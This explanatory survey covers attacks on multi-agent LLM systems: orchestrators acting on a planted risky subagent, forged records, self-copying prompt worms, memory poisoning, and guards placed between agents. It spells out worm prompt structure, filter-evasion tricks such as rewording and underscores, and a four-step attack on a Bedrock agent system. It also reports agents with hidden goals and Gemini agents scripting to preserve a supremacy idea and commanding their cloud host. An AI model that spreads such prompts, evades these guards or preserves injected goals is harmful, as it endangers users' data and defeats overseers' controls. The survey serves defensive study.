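Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, built the TrustFork benchmark to measure whose advice an orchestrator acts on. They started from 30 scenarios, each with a known danger, such as a web page with a hidden instruction, a poisoned memory or a malicious skill (a package of instructions and scripts an agent can install). In one, the user wants to free disk space with an installed cache cleaner whose script deletes far more than it should.

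The orchestrator can't read or change the files itself and has to work through four subagents, A to D. One of them privately aims to ignore the risk, carry out the scenario's attack, or win control of important work. The other three serve the user.

Each subagent also has a label that the orchestrator can read. Labels may give the model's name, its tier (frontier or efficient), or whether it belongs to the orchestrator's own model family. They can be true, false or hidden, and changing a label doesn't change the model behind it. Seven ways of labelling, three private goals and three rules on how many subagents to consult give each scenario 63 versions, for a total of 1,890 tasks across all scenarios.

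Mao and colleagues ran these on 16 systems, each pairing one of eight orchestrating models with one of three harnesses (OpenCode, OpenClaw and Pi). Of 30,240 attempts, 27,826 followed the consultation rule and counted as valid.

### Following advice that another subagent has contradicted

The central measure is the captured authority rate:

rate = (contradicted runs in which the risky subagent keeps control) / (all contradicted runs)

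A run counts as contradicted if another subagent's evidence conflicts with the risky advice. The risky subagent keeps control if the orchestrator adopts its recommendation anyway or lets it carry out the work.

The rate averaged 72.0% across the 16 systems and ranged from 48.0% to 100.0%. The next table shows the eight systems that used OpenCode. Terminal harm is a score from 0 to 100 for how harmful the final state of the files and settings is.

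| Orchestrator | Captured authority rate (%) | Terminal harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 48.6 | 20.5 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 75.1 | 27.6 |
| Kimi-K3 | 92.0 | 12.6 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0 | 13.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 77.0 | 17.9 |
| GLM-4.7 | 86.1 | 34.3 |
| Minimax-M3 | 77.7 | 17.6 |
| Minimax-M2.5 | 76.0 | 31.3 |

The published results table doesn't give the number of contradicted runs behind each percentage, so the 100.0% for Kimi-K2.6 may rest on few cases.

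An AI judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored the runs. On a sample of 96, it agreed with human experts 92.7% of the time about whether the risky subagent had kept control. But the judge saw the same labels as the orchestrator when it scored these decisions, so a false label could have influenced it too. Mao and colleagues planted a risky subagent in every task, so the results don't measure how often subagents give bad advice in ordinary use.

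### Why a system can score badly and still do little harm

Kimi-K3 followed contradicted advice almost twice as often as GPT-5.6-Sol, yet its runs ended with less harm. This is partly because the rate of following contradicted advice excludes runs without a contradiction, which are common. When orchestrators could consult any number of subagents, 73.2% of tasks produced no evidence against any response.

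When the orchestrator adopted an unsafe recommendation, the dangerous action followed in only 42.6% of tasks. Suppose 10 runs in 100 contain a contradiction, and the orchestrator sticks with the risky subagent in nine of them. The captured authority rate is 90%, but if four of those nine runs lead to a dangerous action, only 4% of all runs go wrong in this way.

Some systems avoided harm only by luck. In one run, GLM-5.2 had to annotate an old program from an untrusted source. One subagent checked the program's structure without running it. Another ran it, and the orchestrator treated this as the more thorough check. The program was harmless, but the same decision would have run a malicious one.

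The harm score measures severity rather than frequency. The judge gives a run 0 only if the agents actively blocked the attack, and 20 if the run ended safely because they avoided the danger. Kimi-K3's lower score, 12.6 against GPT-5.6-Sol's 20.5, may therefore partly reflect more active blocking. Neither score is good evidence of how the orchestrator weighs conflicting advice.

### Safer answers that don't decide the outcome

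Consulting more subagents did not reliably protect the orchestrator. When it consulted all four and one recommended something dangerous, a safer answer was available in 84.0% of tasks but determined the outcome in only 25.0%.

Consulting all four reduced the share of tasks in which the orchestrator adopted an unsafe claim from 63.8% to 33.5%. But the share in which the risk carried through to the end fell by only about five percentage points. The additional subagents often supported the risky answer. Evidence against it appeared in 35.2% of tasks, up from 16.2%, and evidence for it in 64.5%, up from 39.0%.

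A subagent can honestly provide this kind of support when it checks the wrong thing. In one run, the orchestrator asked a subagent to verify a new rule in the system's memory file. The subagent confirmed the rule's wording and position but didn't consider its effect, which was to skip permission checks on system directories.

When the orchestrator consulted all four subagents, the risk carried through in 13.4% of tasks if it corrected course before the first action, and in 56.5% if it did so afterwards. Once a dangerous action was complete, the damage remained in 96.1% of cases.

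The harness can also prevent a warning from reaching the orchestrator. A safer answer reached the orchestrator in 65.6% of tasks under OpenCode but in 20.0% under OpenClaw. In one OpenClaw run, a subagent inspecting a malicious archive hit a usage limit. Its findings never reached the orchestrator, and another subagent installed the archive.

These results suggest that developers should make the harness deliver every report and delay irreversible actions until all the reports have arrived. A majority vote would be a poor substitute, since several subagents can make the same shallow check.

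### Swapping the labels

False family labels had the largest reported effect. With true labels, orchestrators obtained the risky subagent's answer in 25.9% of tasks. When the labels were reversed, so that outsiders were labelled as the orchestrator's family and relatives as outsiders, this rose to 74.6%. The share of tasks in which the risky answer governed the work rose less, from 18.1% to 25.3%.

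Mao and colleagues attribute these shifts to the labels alone, but their design doesn't fully support this. Each of the 63 versions of a scenario used a fixed set of models, and in all three of the paper's side-by-side examples, the models changed along with the label. In one, the risky subagent also moved from slot D, which the orchestrator never consulted, to slot A. An orchestrator that tends to start with slot A would consult that subagent more often, whatever its label. A cleaner test would rerun the same task with the same models in the same slots and change only the label.

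The evidence on whether it matters who delivers a correction has a similar weakness. The orchestrator still preferred the risky answer in 24.0% of tasks after a correction from one subagent in its own family, compared with 3.3% when the correction came from another family. However, the orchestrator had consulted the risky subagent first much more often in the same-family cases, so it may already have settled on the risky answer before the correction.

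### Three defences

Mao and colleagues tested three defences, all with Minimax-M3 as the orchestrator. The first hides every label. The second, attestation, has the harness confirm that each label matches the model actually running. The third blocks any action that changes the system until the subagent has made a fresh, read-only check. The table shows the terminal harm scores.

| Defence | OpenCode | OpenClaw | Pi |
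|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| Hide the labels | 18.1 | 14.4 | 22.1 |
| Attest the labels | 24.1 | 16.9 | 23.4 |
| Check before acting | 17.3 | 17.7 | 21.6 |

Mao and colleagues favour hiding the labels, which improved 20 of 24 scores (eight measures under each of three harnesses). Hiding them reduced failures to notice a risk in every harness, but terminal harm rose slightly in two of the three. Checking before acting helped on most measures under OpenCode and Pi, though it raised the time per task under OpenCode from 153 to 341 seconds. Under OpenClaw, where few safer answers reached the orchestrator, it made six of the eight measures worse. The defence results don't include the captured authority rate, so it is unclear whether any of the three defences fixed the problem the benchmark was built to expose.

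Attestation increased harm in every harness, though only marginally under OpenClaw. Mao and colleagues think it made the label more convincing. Attestation can confirm which model subagent B is, but the danger comes from B's private goal, which does not appear on any label.

### Descriptions that agents publish about themselves

An orchestrator that uses outside agents has even less information to judge them by. Under Agent2Agent, a protocol Google released in 2025, each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file describing its skills and how to reach it. The orchestrator reads the card and decides whether to delegate, often with no person involved.

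*We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) checked 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid Agent Cards. Two annotators judged 27 of them suspicious and one malicious. One real card had a line in its marketing text saying its agent should be the top recommendation for certain crypto tools. Attacks of this kind look rare so far, but public Agent Cards are also rare.

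The researchers then added each of ten kinds of manipulation to 60 harmless cards and asked nine models to spot them. GPT-5.5 caught 97.0% of the 600 altered cards and wrongly flagged one of the 60 originals. The other eight models were better at spotting injected commands than inflated claims meant to sway the orchestrator's choice. Claude Opus 4.8 caught every injected command but only 75% of the inflated claims, while GPT-5.4-mini caught 98% of the commands and 52% of the claims. The test was static, so these figures may overstate how well the models detect manipulation.

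No one can tell from an agent's card alone whether the agent has the skills it advertises. A provider can sign the card, but Guirao Aguilera and colleagues point out that a valid signature shows only who published the claims, not whether they are true.

### Bad advice with no command in it

Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested false information that contains no instructions. They used two unmodified commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The agents searched a store of files to answer 180 questions about invented facts, such as who designed a certain object. The researchers left the true record in place and added forged ones. A careful reader could notice that each forgery was dated earlier than the record it claimed to correct and lacked a reference line that every genuine record had.

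The next table shows how many of the 180 questions the system got wrong because of the forgery. The orchestrators were Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, and the cheaper subagents were Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6-Terra.

| Product and forgery | Orchestrator reads the files | Cheaper subagent reads them | Equally strong subagent reads them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, one false annotation | 1 | 20 | 0 |
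| Claude Code, five forged documents | 1 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, one false annotation | 0 | 44 | 1 |

Delegation did little damage when the subagent was as capable as the orchestrator. Most of the errors came from using a cheaper model to do the reading, a common way to save money.

These cases best support the paper's argument. A forged correction notice fooled GPT-5.6-Sol 172 times out of 180 with no subagent involved, and when Wang and Mannby removed the notice's two flaws, it fooled Opus 5 175 times. Using a strong model as the reader therefore helps only when it recognises a flaw in the forgery. To force delegation in Claude Code, the researchers also removed the orchestrator's file tools, so it couldn't check the records itself, as it normally could.

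The systems resisted every forgery that contained an explicit instruction. An input filter trained to detect injected commands would therefore have targeted the one kind of attack that was already failing. The successful forgeries resembled an archivist's note saying that someone had misread a record, which real archives also contain. A reader can detect the false claim only by comparing the note with the other files.

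A filter on the subagent's report would have even less to detect. When Opus 5 read the five forged documents directly, it noted their missing provenance in all 180 runs. Haiku's reports mentioned it in 96 of the 180. In the other 84, the orchestrator received a clear summary of a false record without the main clue that it was forged. The orchestrator still accepted the false claim in 21 of the 96 runs where the report included that clue.

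A guard model would have to open the files and repeat the subagent's work to catch this. That sometimes takes little work. The attack didn't carry over to a code repository, where a quick search can settle most questions of fact. Checking a report on fifty web pages would take much more and would remove most of the reason for delegating.

### When the warning is the attack

Attackers could also exploit an orchestrator that stops whenever a subagent raises an objection, a rule TrustFork might seem to suggest. *Voluntary Servitude* (2026) describes attacks in which ordinary-looking reviews contain an invented hazard, such as a lapsed certification. Agents choosing a service then reasoned their way to rejecting the legitimate providers and picking the attacker's. This worked on six models, although nothing in the reviews was addressed to the model. Telling the agent to find independent support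 before rejecting a provider on safety grounds removed most of the problem. But an attacker can often post several false reviews that support one another, as Wang and Mannby's five forged documents did.

*HARP* (2026) tests a monitor that examines the whole exchange instead of a single message. Before the system acts, the monitor checks whether the final decision contradicts what the specialist agents found, and if so, blocks the run and marks it for audit. This targets the failure TrustFork measures. But the monitor has no contradiction to find when no subagent objects, and in TrustFork 48.8% of tasks produced no contradicting evidence even when all four subagents were consulted. A false objection could also make the monitor block legitimate work.

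Developers can limit the damage without knowing which report is false. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) proposes that even an agent whose output an attacker fully controls should be unable to exceed the authority explicitly delegated to it. Of four widely used frameworks, three had no built-in confinement of this kind and the fourth had only some. Confinement could keep a cache cleaner away from a user's documents, but it wouldn't have helped with the forged records, because that subagent only read files and reported on them, which it had permission to do.

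## Prompts that copy themselves from agent to agent

A forged record or a fake error message mostly affects the system that reads it, but an injected instruction can spread to other models if it includes a command to repeat the whole instruction in the output. The next model to read that output faces the same attack, and if it follows the instruction, it passes the attack on again. The attacker needs to write only one message because the victims' own agents send the copies.

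A prompt that copies itself from agent to agent resembles a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Three research groups built worms for language models in 2024, all in simulated settings.

### Morris II: email assistants

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, named their attack Morris II after the Morris Worm, which spread across the internet in 1988. Their prompt has three parts: a jailbreak *j* that gets the model to obey, an instruction *r* to copy the text, and a malicious task *m*, such as collecting private details from other emails. In slightly simplified form, the prompt must satisfy

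*G*(*a* + *j* + *r* + *m* + *b*) → *a*′ + *j* + *r* + *m* + stolen data + *b*′

where *G* is the model, the plus signs join pieces of text, and *a* and *b* are ordinary text that can change each time. Because *j*, *r* and *m* come out as they went in, the output can serve as the next attack.

The target was an email assistant that uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a store of documents and adds the most relevant ones to the model's prompt. The worm spreads like this:

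1. The attacker emails a first victim, whose assistant saves the message in its database.
2. Someone else writes to the victim, and the assistant looks up old emails to help it reply.
3. The attacker's email is among those it finds.
4. The model obeys the email and writes a reply containing private data and a copy of the prompt.
5. The recipient's assistant saves that reply, and the recipient becomes the next source of infection.

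Nobody has to click on anything, but the assistants must save, retrieve and answer emails automatically.

In the first version of the paper, the researchers wrote an email client, filled it with 50 real emails from one author's account, and connected it to GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. They varied how many old emails the assistant retrieved for each reply. The table gives approximate results for Gemini Pro.

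| Emails retrieved | Chance that the hostile email is among them | Copies itself and steals data, once retrieved | Infects a new assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–15 | 5–10% | 100% | once per 10–20 emails received |
| 20–30 | 20–60% | 40–80% | once per 2–5 |
| 35–50 | 65–100% | 0–30% | about once per 10 |

Retrieving more emails made the assistant more likely to find the hostile one but less likely to copy it correctly, so the worm spread fastest when the assistant retrieved a moderate number. The researchers counted only exact copies, which may understate the risk, since a partial copy can also work.

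*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a revised version used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company. In one configuration, about one in five generated emails infected a new assistant. A later conference version, Cohen's *Here Comes the AI Worm* (2025), reports that each infected client infected 20 others within one to three days. To avoid releasing the worm, Cohen and colleagues ran it only on software they had written.

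### Prompt Infection: chains of agents and a small town

Morris II moved between different users' assistants, whereas Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, studied agents inside a single system. The first agent in a chain read a web page, PDF or email containing a hostile prompt, then passed its work to others, such as a summariser and an editor. The agents ran on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers compared the self-copying prompt with an injection that told the first agent to pass on a command but didn't tell later agents to keep repeating it.

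Self-copying helped the attack most when each agent saw only some of the earlier messages. In that setup, prompts that didn't copy themselves rarely got past the second agent, while the success rate of self-copying prompts was only about 20% lower than when all the agents shared a full message history. With the full history, self-copying helped less on GPT-4o, raising success by about 14% for scams, malware links and false content.

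Data theft was harder because several agents had to cooperate. One read the hostile document, another fetched private records, and a third wrote code to send them out. The prompt included a field where each agent could add data for the next. With a shared history and longer chains, the simpler injection did about 8% better on average, probably because it was difficult for agents to both copy a long prompt and do their part of the theft.

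GPT-4o was better than GPT-3.5 at detecting the attack, but once compromised, it was also better at copying the prompt and carrying out the task. Overall, attacks succeeded more often on GPT-4o. Both models are now old, so the result is mainly a warning that greater capability can also help an attacker.

Lee and Tiwari also simulated a town of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs. They gave one agent the hostile prompt directly, and it reached every agent in an average of 4.7 turns in a town of 10 and about 11 turns in a town of 50. The spread through the town of 10 was close to the fastest possible. If each agent has one partner per turn, the number of infected agents can at most double each turn, so infecting ten takes at least four turns.

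The spread depended on manipulating which memories the agents recalled. Each agent recalled three memories at a time, chosen by how recent, relevant and important they were, and a language model scored importance from 1 to 10. GPT-4o gave the hostile prompt an average of 1.9, but gave it 10 every time when the prompt included an instruction to give it the top score. Without that instruction, the infection died out after three turns.

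### Agent Smith: one image among many agents

In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) spread an image instead of text. Their agents ran on LLaVA-1.5, a small open model that reads text and images, and each agent kept an album of recent images. In every round, the agents formed random pairs. One agent in each pair chose an image from its album and asked a question about it, and the other answered and saved the image.

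The researchers used gradients, as in the suffix attacks, to alter an image until the album search chose it regardless of what the agent was planning to discuss, and both agents produced a particular harmful sentence when shown it. The surrounding software copied the image file, so the models didn't have to reproduce the attack.

One altered image got almost every agent in a population of 256 to produce the harmful sentence by round 24. Ordinary injections, written as text or inside a picture, infected none. The paper's best-known result is a simulation of a million agents, almost all of which were infected before round 32. The opening figure shows the attack starting from one agent, but the researchers put the image in 1,024 albums to save computation. Starting from one would add about 14 rounds by the paper's formula if every exposure caused an infection, so the larger start doesn't change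 the conclusion much.

Real models produced the outputs in all three experiments, but the researchers built the email client, the chains and the populations around them. The results show that models will copy an attack when the surrounding software allows it, but the experiments didn't measure how often real products do.

### The arithmetic of spread

Suppose a compromised agent writes to *k* others, a guard passes each message with probability *p*, and a recipient obeys and repeats it with probability *t*. The expected number of new cases from each compromised agent is

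*R* = *k* × *p* × *t*

Suppose *k* is 10 and *t* is 0.4, which are illustrative figures, not measurements. If the guard stops 90% of the messages, *p* is 0.1 and *R* is 0.4. Each case causes less than one more on average, and the outbreak ends after an average of about 1.7 cases, including the first. If an attacker adapts to the guard and gets 90% of messages through, *R* is 3.6, and the fifth generation alone contains about 600 cases, provided there are enough agents left to infect.

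To keep *R* below 1, the guard must stop more than 75% of the messages in this example, or more than 97.5% if each agent writes to 100 others. A guard that works well for a small team may therefore fail in a large network, even if it recognises attacks just as well.

The formula assumes that the chances for each message are independent, which is unrealistic when agents share a model and a guard. A guard that stops 90% of different hostile prompts may let through every copy of one it misses. If it does, *p* is close to 1 for those copies, and *R* in the example is close to 4. The same applies to *t*. An attacker can try many prompts on a private copy of the model and release one that nearly always works.

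Running agents on different models should help, but only against an attacker who hasn't prepared for all of them. Gu and colleagues built a population in which half the agents ran on LLaVA and half on InstructBLIP. They tuned the image on both models, and it infected almost all the agents of each kind.

Persistent memory raises *k*, because a compromised agent can keep sending the attack in later sessions. If it writes to ten new recipients in each of five sessions, *k* is 50, and *R* rises from 0.4 to 2 even with a guard that stops 90% of attacks. Persistence also helps Morris II spread. At the slowest rate in the table, an assistant that answered 100 emails would infect between 5 and 10 others, as long as the hostile email stayed in its database.

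*Agent Smith* includes forgetting in its equation for the share *c* of agents that carry the image:

d*c*/d*t* = β*c*(1 − *c*)/2 − γ*c*

Here *t* is time, β is the chance that a carrier passes the image on when it asks the question, and γ is the chance that a carrier loses the image in a given round. The equation divides by two because an agent asks the question only half the time. A carrier keeps the image for an average of 1/γ rounds, so it infects about β/(2γ) others when few agents have the image. The outbreak dies out if this number is 1 or less, which gives the paper's condition for a successful defence, β ≤ 2γ.

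When the albums held only two pictures, new pictures quickly pushed out the hostile one. About half the agents produced the harmful sentence in round 16, compared with 78% to 90% when the albums held ten. The smaller albums slowed the spread but didn't stop it. Gu and colleagues had no practical defence that met their condition.

### Spread through memory files

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways an attack can persist. A hostile email or document in a database becomes active only when a search retrieves it. Text in an assistant's long-term memory is more dangerous because the harness adds it to every later conversation. An attacker may not need special access to put it there. Chu describes an attack, MINJA, that planted false memories in an agent just by sending it ordinary queries, and succeeded 98.2% of the time.

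In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether ideas could spread through such files among more recent models. They put six coding agents on a shared project and gave one a system prompt that promoted an idea and urged the agent to spread it. That agent could only send messages. An agent counted as infected if, at the end, its memory file clearly advocated the idea.

A belief in AI supremacy over humans spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, but not among those running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Haiku agents did adopt a passion for whale welfare, and some started writing software to translate whale calls. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones. When Gemini agents adopted the supremacy idea, they often wrote scripts to preserve it, but agents in only one of 20 trials went as far as sending commands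 to the cloud service hosting them.

In a second test, agents met in pairs and lost their conversation history after each session, so the idea could survive only in files. Some versions lasted ten hops, while others changed as they spread. For example, a message about American dominance became a remark about the computer system the agents were using. The researchers' automated search found prompts that resisted this drift by instructing agents to copy the text word for word.

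Other work has targeted popular agent software directly. *AgentWorm* (2026) demonstrated a self-copying attack on OpenClaw, a widely used personal agent. The attack persisted in configuration files that have the authority of a system prompt. Zha and Wang got a worm to spread between agent frameworks through files that the agents load automatically. Both groups tested their attacks in controlled environments.

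### Demonstrations and attacks in use

Brodt and colleagues catalogued 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. They call prompts that behave like malware "promptware" and divide an attack into seven stages: getting the prompt in, jailbreaking the model, exploring the system, persisting, receiving remote commands, spreading, and carrying out the attacker's goal.

Attacks became more elaborate over this period. None of the three cases from 2023 spread beyond the first system, but three of the 12 from 2024 did, as did eight of the 21 from 2025 and early 2026. "Spreading" is defined broadly here and includes an assistant opening another app on the same device. Only four of the 36 cases clearly involve a prompt that copies itself to new agents or users: Morris II, Prompt Infection, AgentHopper and ZombieAgent.

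The last two involved commercial products. AgentHopper, from December 2025, targeted AI coding assistants and used code repositories to persist and reach new victims. ZombieAgent, from January 2026, entered ChatGPT through an email or file, saved itself in long-term memory and could copy itself onward. The catalogue mixes researchers' demonstrations with real incidents and doesn't describe either of these as an uncontrolled outbreak.

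Some attacks that don't copy themselves have caused real losses. In November 2024, someone persuaded an AI agent called Freysa to hand over $47,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet. Individual parts of a worm have also worked in real products. In October 2024, for example, an attack on ChatGPT stored an instruction in the agent's memory to keep fetching new commands from a web page, which let the attacker change its task after the initial injection.

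Agent social networks seem well suited to worms, because agents there routinely read text written by strangers' agents. Moltbook, the best-known example, connected tens of thousands of agents at its peak, according to Papadopoulos and colleagues. They used it as motivation for their experiments but didn't test their prompts on it. Researchers have demonstrated self-copying prompts, but criminals don't appear to have used them. A limited search found no report of one spreading among deployed agents outside its makers' control, on Moltbook or elsewhere, though an outbreak could go unnoticed because few people read the messages that agents send each other.

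"AI worm" can also mean a program that uses a language model to find and exploit weaknesses in ordinary computers. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes one that spread to an average of 20 machines in seven-day laboratory runs and installed its own copy of the model on those with suitable hardware. It can infect machines that don't run AI agents, so filtering messages between agents wouldn't stop it.

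### Defences and their measured effect

Cohen and colleagues built a guard called the Virtual Donkey, which compares a model's input with its output, because a self-copying prompt makes the two unusually similar. The guard caught every worm in their tests, including some with unfamiliar jailbreaks, and wrongly flagged 1.5% of legitimate cases. At that rate, 10,000 harmless emails would produce 150 false alarms.

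*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of defences for retrieval systems, classes this guard's result as non-adaptive and reports that adaptive attacks have made other document detectors miss up to 96% of hostile texts. An attacker could try to evade the Virtual Donkey by telling each model to rephrase the prompt. The drifting ideas in *Mind Viruses* show that a message can keep spreading while its wording changes, although its purpose may change too. An attacker who needs the exact instructions to stay intact would find it harder to avoid a similarity check.

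Lee and Tiwari tested a simpler defence, which labels each message with the name of the agent that wrote it. On its own, the label reduced attack success by only 5%. It worked much better when combined with other defences. With an instruction never to alter the user's request, the success rate fell to 3%, and with a special symbol marking agents' text, no attacks succeeded.

The symbol alone also stopped every attack until the researchers put underscores between the words of the hostile prompt. Then 76% of attacks succeeded. The researchers wrote all their attacks by hand and acknowledge that automated ones might get past the labels, so the combination's perfect score may not hold for other attacks.

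In experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, agents were almost totally immune to self-spreading ideas when each agent's system prompt included a short warning about them. The researchers tried more than 150 prompts against this defence over 15 generations of automated search, which makes the result better evidence than a static test. However, the prompt reminders that Deep and colleagues tested also worked for a long time before failing.

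Brodt and colleagues recommend defences at every stage, such as asking the user before an agent writes to long-term memory. They rate each defence on cost and convenience but don't measure how well the defences work together. Chu found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions, so developers can't easily compare defences against the most persistent worms.

Developers can also lower *k* by limiting which agents can write to each other, which doesn't require recognising hostile text. In the coding project, far fewer agents adopted the ideas when the first infected agent could reach only one colleague, who then had to pass them to the rest. But the researchers had developed those prompts in a team where every agent could write to every other, and prompts designed for the restricted network might have spread further.

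## Guards placed between agents: a six-agent pipeline and Amazon Bedrock

Self-copying prompts, forged records and relayed commands all reach their targets as text, which developers already have tools to screen. A sceptic could therefore argue that multi-agent systems have no special security gap. On this view, another model's output is one more untrusted input, like a web page or an email, and developers only need to put their existing guards at every internal step as well as at the system's input.

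Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives its customers much the same advice. In *Secure agent inputs and outputs*, it tells developers to check tool outputs, stored memories and messages between agents as carefully as the risk requires. It also ranks organisations on a five-level scale. Those at the lowest level check only what users type, if they check anything, and those at the second level check traffic between agents inconsistently. If most failures happen because nobody installed a guard inside the system, developers can remedy them by installing one.

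### A filter on tool traffic

The best evidence for the sceptic comes from *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025), which puts two filters between an agent and its tools. The Minimizer removes any private details the tool doesn't need from the agent's requests. The Sanitizer, a language model, receives the user's task and each tool's reply, and rewrites the reply without any injected instructions. The agent can still use a document that contained an injection.

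On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent, attacks succeeded in 58% of test cases without a defence and in none with the Sanitizer. With the Sanitizer, the agent also completed more tasks while under attack (69%, up from 50%), but fewer when there was no attack (74%, down from 83%). Adding the Minimizer reduced both completion rates to under 60% and could not improve on the attack success rate, which was already zero.

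Bhagwatkar and colleagues see this success partly as a sign of weak benchmarks. Agent Security Bench, another popular test, adds the attacker's tool to the agent's options even when the agent didn't select it, then counts any use of that tool as a successful attack. When the researchers let the agent choose its own tools, the attacks' success rate fell from 74% to 9% without any defence. In AgentDojo, some injections overwrote information the agent needed, such as the amount on a bill, so the agent failed its task whether or not it obeyed the attacker. Most of the attacks were also rigid and easy to recognise.

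The researchers then tried harder attacks on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, moving to the next kind only when the previous one failed. Standard attacks never got past the Sanitizer. Templates that disguised the injection as trustworthy metadata succeeded in 12.5% of cases, and a language model that knew about the defence and revised its attacks over only ten rounds added another 17.5%. In total, the Sanitizer failed in 30% of cases, despite its perfect score on the benchmark. PromptArmor, a rival defence that finds and deletes injections, failed in about 76%.

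The Sanitizer also needs a trustworthy statement of the task. Bhagwatkar and colleagues assume the user has supplied it, but a subagent gets its task from an orchestrator. If a hostile report has already changed the orchestrator's plan, a filter beside the subagent will compare incoming text with the wrong task. Developers could give every filter the user's original request instead, but a request such as "prepare the quarterly accounts" is little help in deciding whether a subagent should open a particular file.

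### The Bedrock test

Bedrock is Amazon's service for building applications on language models. In Unit 42's *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents*, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks attacked a sample Bedrock application for managing energy use. It had a supervisor agent and three specialists, all running on Amazon's Nova Premier model with default prompts. Bedrock's guardrails were off. The attacker was an ordinary user with access to the chat window, and worked in four steps:

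1. Find out whether the supervisor handles every request or a router sends simple ones straight to a specialist.
2. Ask in general terms what the specialists can do. The supervisor had instructions not to disclose its agents or tools, but it described them well enough for the attacker to work out what each one was for.
3. Write a request that the supervisor or router will pass to a chosen specialist unchanged.
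4. Use that request to make the specialist reveal its instructions or misuse its tools.

In one demonstration, the agent for solar panels opened a fraudulent support ticket that gave the attacker a refund. Unit 42 found no flaw in Bedrock itself, and Bedrock's built-in guardrail against prompt attacks stopped every attack once Unit 42 turned it on. Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells its own protection for agents, so it had no commercial reason to exaggerate how well Amazon's worked.

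This supports the sceptic less than it seems to, because the attacker typed everything into the chat window, where the guardrail could block it before any agent passed it on. Unit 42 doesn't report testing a hostile document that entered through a specialist agent, or an attacker who rewrote messages after the guardrail had blocked them. It also doesn't say how many attempts were made.

By default, a guardrail attached to an Amazon Bedrock agent checks the user's input and the agent's final answer, but not what the agent sends to its tools or gets back, according to AWS's *Securing Amazon Bedrock Agents*. Developers have to add those checks themselves. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* provides code that screens text before the agent starts work, before a tool runs and after the tool returns a result.

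The sample code submits tool results to the guardrail as "output", but AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* shows settings for the prompt-attack filter only on inputs. A developer who copied the sample would probably screen tool results for private data and offensive content but not for injected instructions. With one common way of calling a model, the filter also ignores any text that the developer hasn't tagged as user input, so a report from another agent would need that tag even though no user wrote it.

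### The same check at six points

Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *ChannelGuard*, tested the sceptic's proposal more directly. Their pipeline had a planner, three workers and a final writer, with the same kind of gate at six points: on the user's request, the planner's subtasks, tool results, stored memories, the workers' output and the combined answers. Each gate compares every sentence with a list of 20 known attack phrases and computes

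risk(text) = the highest similarity between any sentence and any listed phrase

where similarity is the cosine of the angle between two numerical representations of meaning. The gate blocks text that scores 0.60 or more, cuts text that scores between 0.42 and 0.60 to its first two sentences, and lets the rest through. This takes about five milliseconds and no extra model call.

The gates blocked all 30 attacks hidden in tool results on each of five models, but four of the models had also resisted all 30 without the gates. The fifth, the small open model Qwen3-4B, had failed only twice. When the researchers reworded attacks to avoid the listed phrases, 57% to 67% succeeded, almost the same rate as without the gates.

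There is even less evidence about messages between agents. At the default setting, the gate on the combined answers never blocked anything, and the gate on the planner's subtasks rarely did. When an attack tried to push all the workers towards the same answer, the gate on the workers' output blocked all 30 runs on Qwen and 11 of 30 on Llama 3.1 8B. But the attack had succeeded only twice on each model without any gates, and it still succeeded twice on Llama with the gates in place. Hossain and colleagues showed that developers can install a check at every step with little overhead, but their attacks between agents were too weak to show whether the checks prevent much harm.

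Their results partly support the sceptic. GPT-5 ran behind Microsoft's own content filter, which stopped 54 of 90 attacks hidden in tool results and memories, and the model resisted the other 36. An ordinary commercial filter can evidently recognise some attacks that arrive through internal channels, but a developer who switches to another provider may lose that protection without noticing.

### Six agents and 14 routes of attack

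Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, measured attacks between agents separately and compared four defences against them. In their system for analysing financial documents, an orchestrator coordinates a retrieval agent that reads company filings, a code agent, an analysis agent, a compliance agent that checks results against regulations, and an output agent. The attacker controls some of the content these agents read but none of the agents.

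Paul and Nandy identified 14 attack routes and wrote 50 payloads for each. They ran the system on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, which are all old models, and reported the highest success rate of the three. They counted an attempt as successful if it made an agent act outside its permitted role.

Four of the routes run between agents. A compromised agent can plant instructions in its report (36% of attempts succeeded), imitate a system message (34%), send so much text that it pushes the receiver's instructions out of its context (28%), or request work from agents outside the planned chain (26%). Their average success rate is 31%, compared with 43% for attacks through tool outputs and 19% through user input. The other three routes disrupt how the orchestrator assigns work, combines results or decides when to stop.

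The four defences work as follows:

- **Signing:** each message carries a cryptographic signature that identifies the sending agent, and a provenance record of the task and earlier contributors. Receivers quarantine unsigned messages.
- **Sanitising:** software at each agent's boundary checks the format of every message, runs a small classifier that looks for instructions, and enforces a length limit.
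- **Limited permissions:** each agent can use only the tools its role requires. The retrieval agent can fetch documents but can't run code, and a gateway outside the models enforces this.
- **Anomaly detection:** a monitor compares traffic with a map of who should message whom, and flags unexpected recipients, unusual volumes or steps out of order.

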